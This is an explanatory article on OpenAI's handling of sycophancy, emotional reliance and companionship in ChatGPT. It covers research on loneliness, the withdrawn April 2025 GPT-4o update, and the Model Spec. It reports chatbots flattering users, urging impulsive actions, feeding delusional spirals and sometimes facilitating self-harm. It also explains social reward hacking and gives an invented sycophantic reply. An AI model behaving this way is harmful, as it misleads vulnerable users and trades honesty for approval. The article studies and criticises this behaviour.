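# OpenAI on emotional reliance, sycophancy and companionship in ChatGPT

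## What are emotional reliance and sycophancy, and what does OpenAI say ChatGPT is for?

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Most users want help with writing, study or practical questions. Some also tell it about their grief, their quarrels and their love lives, and a few treat it as a friend or partner. OpenAI and outside researchers worry that such users may rely on it instead of other people, and that it may tell them what they want to hear. Since March 2025 the company has published research on the subject, withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and announced and then shelved a plan to allow erotic text for adults.

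Affective use, the broadest term in this debate, is defined by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) as AI use that involves emotional engagement. It includes asking for comfort and expressing affection, and does not imply harm. To find such use without reading people's conversations, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each uses a language model to answer one narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot used a pet name.

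Companionship means using a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes how people form bonds with chatbots, confide in them and attribute empathy to them, partly because chatbots are always available and don't judge.

Emotional reliance is OpenAI's term for an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that displaces other people or the user's own life. The company used the term before its 2025 research. AllSides (2024) reported in August that OpenAI had warned of emotional reliance in a report on GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. During testing, OpenAI had seen users form an emotional relationship with the model and seem sad to give it up.

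Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The term describes the model's answers, which can be sycophantic even when no feelings are involved, as when a chatbot approves a faulty spreadsheet because the user sounds sure of it.

An invented exchange shows how the terms differ. Ruth writes to ChatGPT at midnight that her sister has forgotten her birthday again, that she is done with her, and that ChatGPT is the only one who listens. ChatGPT answers that she is right to cut her sister off and that it will always be there for her. Ruth's message is affective use. The answer is sycophantic because it endorses a drastic step based on only one side of the story. If Ruth talks to ChatGPT most nights as she would to a friend, that is companionship, and it may do her no harm. It becomes emotional reliance if the chats replace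 her sister, her friends or her sleep, and the promise to always be there encourages this. A sympathetic reply that asked what else was going on in her sister's life would have met the same need without flattering her.

### How training gives a chatbot its manner

Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages, though the details differ. In pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. The network can then continue almost any text, from an encyclopaedia entry to an angry forum post, but it has no consistent style yet. In fine-tuning, the developers train it on examples of the replies they want, and it learns to imitate the tone and format of those replies.

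Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage shapes much of what users experience as personality, and the result depends on what the score measures. The score is often based on human preference. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a separate "preference model" learns to predict their choices, so that it can score millions of answers no person will read.

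This procedure can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that raters pick an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55 times in 100. In the standard formulation, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The best solution multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by e^(0.2/β). If the model initially gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the model agrees with the user in 88% of cases.

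A rater, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, judges an answer within moments of reading it. Ruth would probably have approved of hers that night. The score would not reflect whether, a month later, she regretted the breach with her sister, unless the developers found a way to measure that. A system that learns from approval therefore learns what people like at the time, which is often, but not always, good for them.

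Experiments on real preference data support this, though less starkly than the arithmetic might suggest. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* examined the preference model that Anthropic, a rival company, used in training its Claude 2 chatbot. The researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. These answers were less truthful than those selected the same way after the preference model was prompted to favour truth. Both people and preference models tended to prefer answers that corrected a user's mistake over well-written ones that confirmed it, but not always. Stronger optimisation made some kinds of sycophancy worse and others better. Approval is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, and how much flattery it encourages depends on what else the score rewards.

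Phang and colleagues call the general problem "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is an older term for when a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the social version, an AI exploits human social cues to raise its preference ratings, for example through sycophancy or mirroring (copying a user's manner). This can happen without any intention on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The researchers grant that an emotionally engaging chatbot can also offer real support. A warm answer may therefore deserve its high rating, and the rating alone cannot distinguish support from manipulation. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

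### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI and MIT researchers wrote in March 2025 that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", but that people may choose to use it that way because of its conversational style.

The company's fullest account of the limits it sets on ChatGPT's warmth came that June in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* by Joanne Jang (2025), who led its work on model behaviour and policy. Jang argued that people have always treated objects as if they were alive, but that ChatGPT differs from a car with a name because it answers. For a lonely person, its steady attention can feel like companionship. Jang distinguished whether a model is conscious, which she thought science could not settle without clear tests, from how conscious it seems. OpenAI largely controls how conscious a model seems through the examples and tone it reinforces after pretraining.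 It wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". The model should have no invented life story, romantic interests or fear of death, since these would invite unhealthy attachment.

The essay drew objections from opposite sides. A commenter signing as Starling wrote that adults in such relationships know what they are doing and that OpenAI should trust them. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* argued that careful design misses the point when people already feel intimate with AI. Jang had already acknowledged part of this second objection, noting that even users who are certain AI is not conscious can form deep attachments. If so, a model that is honest about its nature will clear up confusion but won't necessarily prevent reliance.

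OpenAI's more formal commitments are in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The February edition (OpenAI, 2025) asks the model to assume that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a conversation seems to conflict with those goals, the model should say so once, briefly and respectfully, and then accept the user's decision without nagging. This addresses the problem of momentary approval directly, but mildly.

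The Spec also ranks its rules by who can override them, and its rule on emotional reliance ranks above its rule on sycophancy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level rules of the February edition, which are defaults that a user can change by explicit instruction. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" at root level, the highest, which neither users nor developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. So a user may ask for uncritical praise, but no instruction should get the model to encourage withdrawal from other people.

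OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post of 4 August, rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company wanted users to leave having done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also wrote that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to, and pay for, what is useful. That reasoning works better for a spreadsheet assistant than it does here, because a satisfied user and an emotionally reliant one may both come back every day. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises the Spec's promise to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which similarly requires someone to decide what time was beneficial.

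None of these texts reliably describes how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of their current behaviour. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the model something that contradicts it.

### How common personal use is

The lowest widely cited figure comes from a 2025 study in which Chatterji and colleagues sorted 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own sample of American ChatGPT users, the same topics made up 3.2% of conversations.

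On 29 November 2026, the *New York Times* published a much larger number in "A.I. Is His Wingman", by Kashmir Hill. It came from an internal document that an OpenAI employee had given the newspaper. Faisal (2026) summarises the *Times* report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. According to the document, about 15% of conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI has not published the figure or how it was calculated.

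The two results are compatible because they count different things. Life advice is a wider category than relationships and personal reflection. By the document's figures, more than half of it concerns something other than interpersonal problems, and the 2025 study could have classified much of that as practical guidance, since Zhao and colleagues give advice-seeking as an example of that category. Counting only the interpersonal part reduces the 15% to about 7%. The units also differ. A share of conversations counts a two-line question and a two-hour talk equally, while a share of messages gives the long talk more weight, so the same behaviour can produce different percentages. Use may also have grown between the two counts, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gap that explains.

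Neither number measures emotional reliance. Someone who asks once how to word an apology adds to the 15% without being emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Small percentages can still represent many people, because ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to the figure Phang and colleagues cite.

According to Faisal, OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned internally that the chatbot could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give firm answers to questions that have none, such as whether a former partner will love the user again. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges a similar fault in its own assistant. The behaviour OpenAI's team described is nearly the opposite of what the company had called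 for in August 2025, when it wrote that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. OpenAI told the *Times* that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions.

### Events from March 2025 to December 2026

- 21 March 2025: OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish two studies of affective use.
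- April 2025: OpenAI releases an update that makes GPT-4o overly agreeable, then withdraws it.
- June 2025: Jang publishes the essay on human-AI relationships.
- 4 August 2025: OpenAI sets out what it optimises ChatGPT for and introduces break reminders.
- August 2025: GPT-5 replaces the earlier models in ChatGPT, and many users complain of a disrupted relationship with the chatbot, as the Taipei Times (2025) reports.
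- 12 September 2025: OpenAI revises the Model Spec, adding the section "No other objectives".
- 3 October 2025: OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress.
- October 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces a plan to allow erotica for adults, which the company later shelves.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI adds "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec.
- 18 December 2025: OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it explains in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).
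- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- 25 March 2026: OpenAI explains how it writes the Model Spec and releases tests of how well its models follow it.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI clarifies the Model Spec's principles on relational interactions with teenagers.
- 29 November 2026: The *New York Times* reports the internal figures on life advice.

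## Does using ChatGPT make people lonelier or emotionally dependent?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out how personal conversations with ChatGPT affect people in two studies published on 21 March 2025, one of everyday use and one a randomised trial. In both, the heaviest users fared worse. Neither study showed that ChatGPT was the cause, and in October 2025 the trial's researchers dropped their claims that some ways of using it were better than others. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that using AI adds to loneliness, though the effect was small in the one that studied ChatGPT users.

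### Affective use among voice users

For the first study, Phang and colleagues ran their 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the model. If one of them finds such signs, the system runs the related classifiers from a second tier of twenty narrower ones. Twelve of those examine the user's messages, six examine ChatGPT's, and two examine an exchange between them. This saves much computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but the narrower classifiers are never run on conversations that the first tier misses.

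The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, for three months and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Users joined the heavy-use group if they ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day. Most users almost never triggered a classifier, but a few in the top tenth triggered one in more than half of their conversations, so an average over all users would hide that small group almost completely.

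A survey of both groups drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The differences were modest, with heavy users somewhat more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The survey answers correlated with the classifier results, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, although the researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples.

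These results do not represent ChatGPT users in general. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations, so a study of voice users will find more affective use than a study of all users. The analysis covered only English, and the survey appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. OpenAI later published estimates of emotional reliance across all its users.

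### The trial and its revision

The second study could in principle separate cause from correlation, because the researchers decided who used which chatbot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28-day study. Seven of the paper's authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

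In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice appeared to help. People who used it seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, although the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day did worse on all four outcomes:

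| Outcome | What the questionnaire covers | Coefficient for daily use, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feelings of isolation | 0.03 |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences | 0.04 |

Each coefficient is the change in score associated with one more unit of daily use. The signs are more informative than the sizes because the questionnaires use different scales. The 0.10 for emotional dependence is therefore not necessarily a larger effect than the 0.03 for loneliness.

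*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* was revised on 2 October 2025, and its main result changed. The new abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, which varied the voice and the type of conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The abstract does not explain the change, and 404 Media was still quoting the March version when it covered a later study of chatbots and loneliness.

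The apparent benefit of voice in the first analysis may have come from adjusting for time spent on the chatbot. Phang and colleagues, describing the same trial, wrote that voice went with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration", which means comparing voice users with text users who spent the same amount of time on the chatbot. That comparison may mislead because the assignment to voice or text itself changed how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16.

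Suppose that neither text nor the engaging voice affects loneliness, and that lonely people talk longer with both. A text user who spends six minutes a day is well above the text average, and so is probably lonelier than most text users. A voice user who spends six minutes is typical of the voice group. Comparing these two users would make voice seem to reduce loneliness, even though it has no effect. Adjusting for time therefore reintroduces a difference between the groups that random assignment had removed.

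Suppose the two groups are equally lonely on average, and loneliness rises by *s* points with each extra daily minute within a group. A regression that holds minutes constant will then wrongly give the engaging voice an effect of −*s* × (6.16 − 4.35), or −1.81*s*. Since heavier users in the trial were lonelier, *s* is positive, and the error makes voice look beneficial, as it did in the March version. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, avoids the problem. This may be why the benefit disappeared, though there could have been other reasons for revising the analysis.

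The revised result does not show that voice and text are equally safe. With about 330 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Adjusting for people's starting scores would make smaller differences easier to detect, but the trial could still easily have missed a small effect.

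### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT, but participants chose how much to use it, so random assignment does not support the finding that remained after the revision. Fang acknowledged this problem in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, asking whether lonely people use the chatbot more or heavier use makes people lonelier.

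Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps only partly. A participant who falls out with her sister in the second week may end the month lonelier and have spent more time with ChatGPT, even if the chats did her no harm or helped her.

A longer study suggests that loneliness and social use of chatbots may each increase the other. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people over a year. According to PsyPost, between 26% and 30% said in each survey that they used chatbots for social purposes. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more of this use four months later, and people who increased their use tended to report more isolation at the next survey. This order makes it less likely that loneliness alone explains the link. But the study was observational and relied on self-reports, so a third factor, such as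 worsening health, could have driven both.

The MIT trial has other weaknesses as a test of harm. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare different ways of using it but couldn't compare users with non-users. If ChatGPT had made all nine groups equally lonelier, comparing them would not have revealed the increase. About 61% of the people recruited did not complete the trial, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for two hours every night.

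### Comparing users with people who use AI less

In a French experiment, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The MIT trial lacked this comparison. The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often. The researchers had publicly registered the design in advance, as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

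The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so it had far more statistical power than the MIT trial. A sample that large can reliably detect differences of around 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small. Osmonbekov reports that participants enjoyed the conversations even as they spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that talking with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call someone.

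The treatment group had to talk about personal matters every day, whether or not they wanted to, and the control group had no equivalent task. Dwelling on one's troubles daily might make some people feel worse even without a chatbot, and the study's design can't rule out that explanation.

A smaller trial did include such a task. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, one group messaged a chatbot, another messaged a fellow student, and the third wrote short journal entries. The chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats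 a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li's explanation was that students could receive support from the chatbot but could not give any back. The trial found that the chatbot had no benefit for loneliness, a weaker result than the harm found in France.

Some experiments over shorter periods have found a benefit. Knowledge at Wharton describes a series in which a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week. These results and the French ones can both be right if a chat relieves loneliness for an hour but replaces a dinner or phone call that would have helped more over a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) saw early signs of such a pattern after a month of exposure. They warned that AI built for immediate appeal could keep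 people wanting more of it without providing what human relationships normally do.

### What happened when ChatGPT users stopped

For a deactivation trial published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device.

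Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their emotional state did not measurably change.

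Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The most likely explanation is therefore that AI had replaced small everyday contacts. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If that is the cause, people can become lonelier from using ChatGPT without relying on it emotionally, and making it less warm would not help them.

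In the trial, how much people used AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from stopping. This does not fit a simple account in which each minute with AI adds to loneliness. Those who had held ChatGPT accounts longest gained more, which the researchers suggest is because AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines.

Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02) among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no statistically significant difference in use between the groups. A lasting benefit might be explained by renewed friendships or by participants' beliefs about how giving up AI should have affected them, since everyone knew how long they had abstained.

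Payment and dropout complicate the comparison further. The researchers offered the two-week group $80 for abstaining and paid the one-day group $5.71. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the intervention period, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Reweighting the data to correct for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it can only correct for differences that the researchers measured. They had also planned the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. The trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it.

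In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied companion chatbots, a use that the deactivation trial largely missed. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships.

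This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues. With roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effect of giving up AI was about a quarter of that size. The finding about humanlike chatbots is a correlation within the trial, because the researchers did not assign people to see the chatbot as human.

### Attachment and addiction

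A reliable link between chatbot use and emotional dependence would not show that users are addicted to ChatGPT or attached to it in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either. In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, gets the confidence to explore the world from them, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm.

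The emotional dependence score in the MIT trial covers only part of attachment. Distress at separation is one of the four signs of attachment, and the grief some users expressed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o resembles it. But a high score does not mean that the chatbot gives someone the confidence to go out and do other things, as a parent or partner might. Such bonds are also hard to classify. For example, in one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

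The review is itself limited evidence. It was not designed to cover every relevant study, it did not pool the results statistically, and the records of its original search were lost. Two of the 12 studies it covered had not been peer reviewed. It concludes that researchers have not demonstrated attachment or addiction, which leaves open whether some users experience them.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Researchers have instead adapted criteria from gaming, social media and internet use. A person who stops seeing friends because ChatGPT is easier company meets OpenAI's description of emotional reliance, whether or not a psychologist would call it attachment or addiction.

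## Why did GPT-4o begin to flatter its users, and what did OpenAI change?

OpenAI says an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic through the combined effect of several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days and later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its newer models score much better on those tests, though OpenAI designs the tests and grades most of the answers automatically. Chat logs from people who say ChatGPT harmed them suggest that GPT-4o's flattery was not limited to the April update.

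### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On 2 May it published the fuller of its two explanations, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The paper says that, as well as flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, much like the invented reply that encouraged Ruth to cut off her sister.

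By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short first explanation OpenAI published that week. OpenAI admitted in the post that it had focused on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This may do little to reduce emotional reliance, because someone who has replaced their friends with ChatGPT can stay satisfied for a long time.

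### How small changes added up

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The relative weight of these signals shaped the model's behaviour.

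The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' ratings probably increased sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased it in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

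A toy example with invented scores shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds approval to quality with weight *w*, the honest reply totals 0.8 + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5.

Now suppose that the developers choose a weight of 0.4, which seems safe, and that another change happens to reduce the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7:

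| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, approval 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Quality 1, approval 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Quality 0.7, approval 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Quality 0.7, approval 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The honest reply wins after either change alone and loses after both. Engineers who tested the changes separately would see nothing wrong.

A model shifts from honesty to flattery gradually, not at a threshold. Under the standard reinforcement learning formula described earlier, with β at 0.1 and the two replies equally likely at the start, the model would flatter in 12% of cases with no approval signal. Adding approval at 0.4 would raise this to 40%, and also weakening the quality signal would raise it to 55%. Most of the increase comes while the honest reply still scores higher, so developers would need to measure flattery directly to notice it.

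OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. The explanation is plausible and fits what other researchers have found about preference data, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their reactions with other users'.

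The offline results for the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company gave the offline and A/B results more weight than its testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

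The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. Thumbs ratings had also just become part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on the test. Testing it on more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. The experts' judgement was vaguer, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked.

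OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus. This only partly explains the gap in its testing, because the company had warned of emotional reliance on GPT-4o in August 2024 and had published its classifiers for detecting affective use five weeks before the update. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance and mirroring part of the launch process.

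It promised several changes to that process:

- It would treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
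- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it could have reversed the April decision. But it is hard to verify, since outsiders usually don't see the models OpenAI holds back.

### Did GPT-4o stay too agreeable?

Withdrawing the update restored an earlier version of GPT-4o whose sycophancy OpenAI's staff had already been discussing. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that the new model was less sycophantic, was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it still had to improve.

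In November 2025 two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits include allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

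These are allegations, not findings. OpenAI has denied them in one case, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding.

Moore and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what chatbots wrote, from 391,562 messages in the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. They found many of these people through a support group. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, although the researchers could not identify which model nine participants used. They had a language model label each message using 28 categories. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot claimed great importance for the user or the conversation, for example by telling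 one person that their idea was the kind that becomes worth billions.

The 70% figure probably overstates flattery in the ordinary sense. It includes messages in which the chatbot summarised what the user had said to show that it understood, as good listeners also do. These made up 36.3% of all chatbot messages. The labels also matched the majority view of human raters in only 77.9% of the messages checked. But the chatbot told people that their ideas were historic about as often as it summarised what they had said, and that is harder to excuse.

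These logs support the critics on one point. The April update was fully in use for only about four days, while some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months, so the update can account for only a small part of the sycophancy in the logs. But the combined figures do not show whether the restored version flattered people less than the April one. They also do not show how common such conversations were, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The researchers found sycophancy in GPT-5's messages too, but had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

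The study also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since people who feel attached to a chatbot may both declare it and keep talking. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of these.

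Moore told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. In these long exchanges, a user becomes increasingly confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's agreement can cause a spiral even when the user weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

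A simpler calculation shows how repeated agreement can mislead someone. Suppose a man thinks his new theory of physics has a 1% chance of being right, and assumes ChatGPT is twice as likely to agree with a correct theory as with a wrong one. Each agreement then doubles the odds he gives his theory. If he treats ten agreements as independent, he becomes 91% sure. But if ChatGPT would have agreed with any theory, its agreement is no evidence for his. Such models show that sycophancy can cause delusions, but they don't measure how often it does.

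### Emotional reliance becomes a safety test

OpenAI has publicly responded to these concerns mainly by retraining its models and publishing test results. On 27 October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

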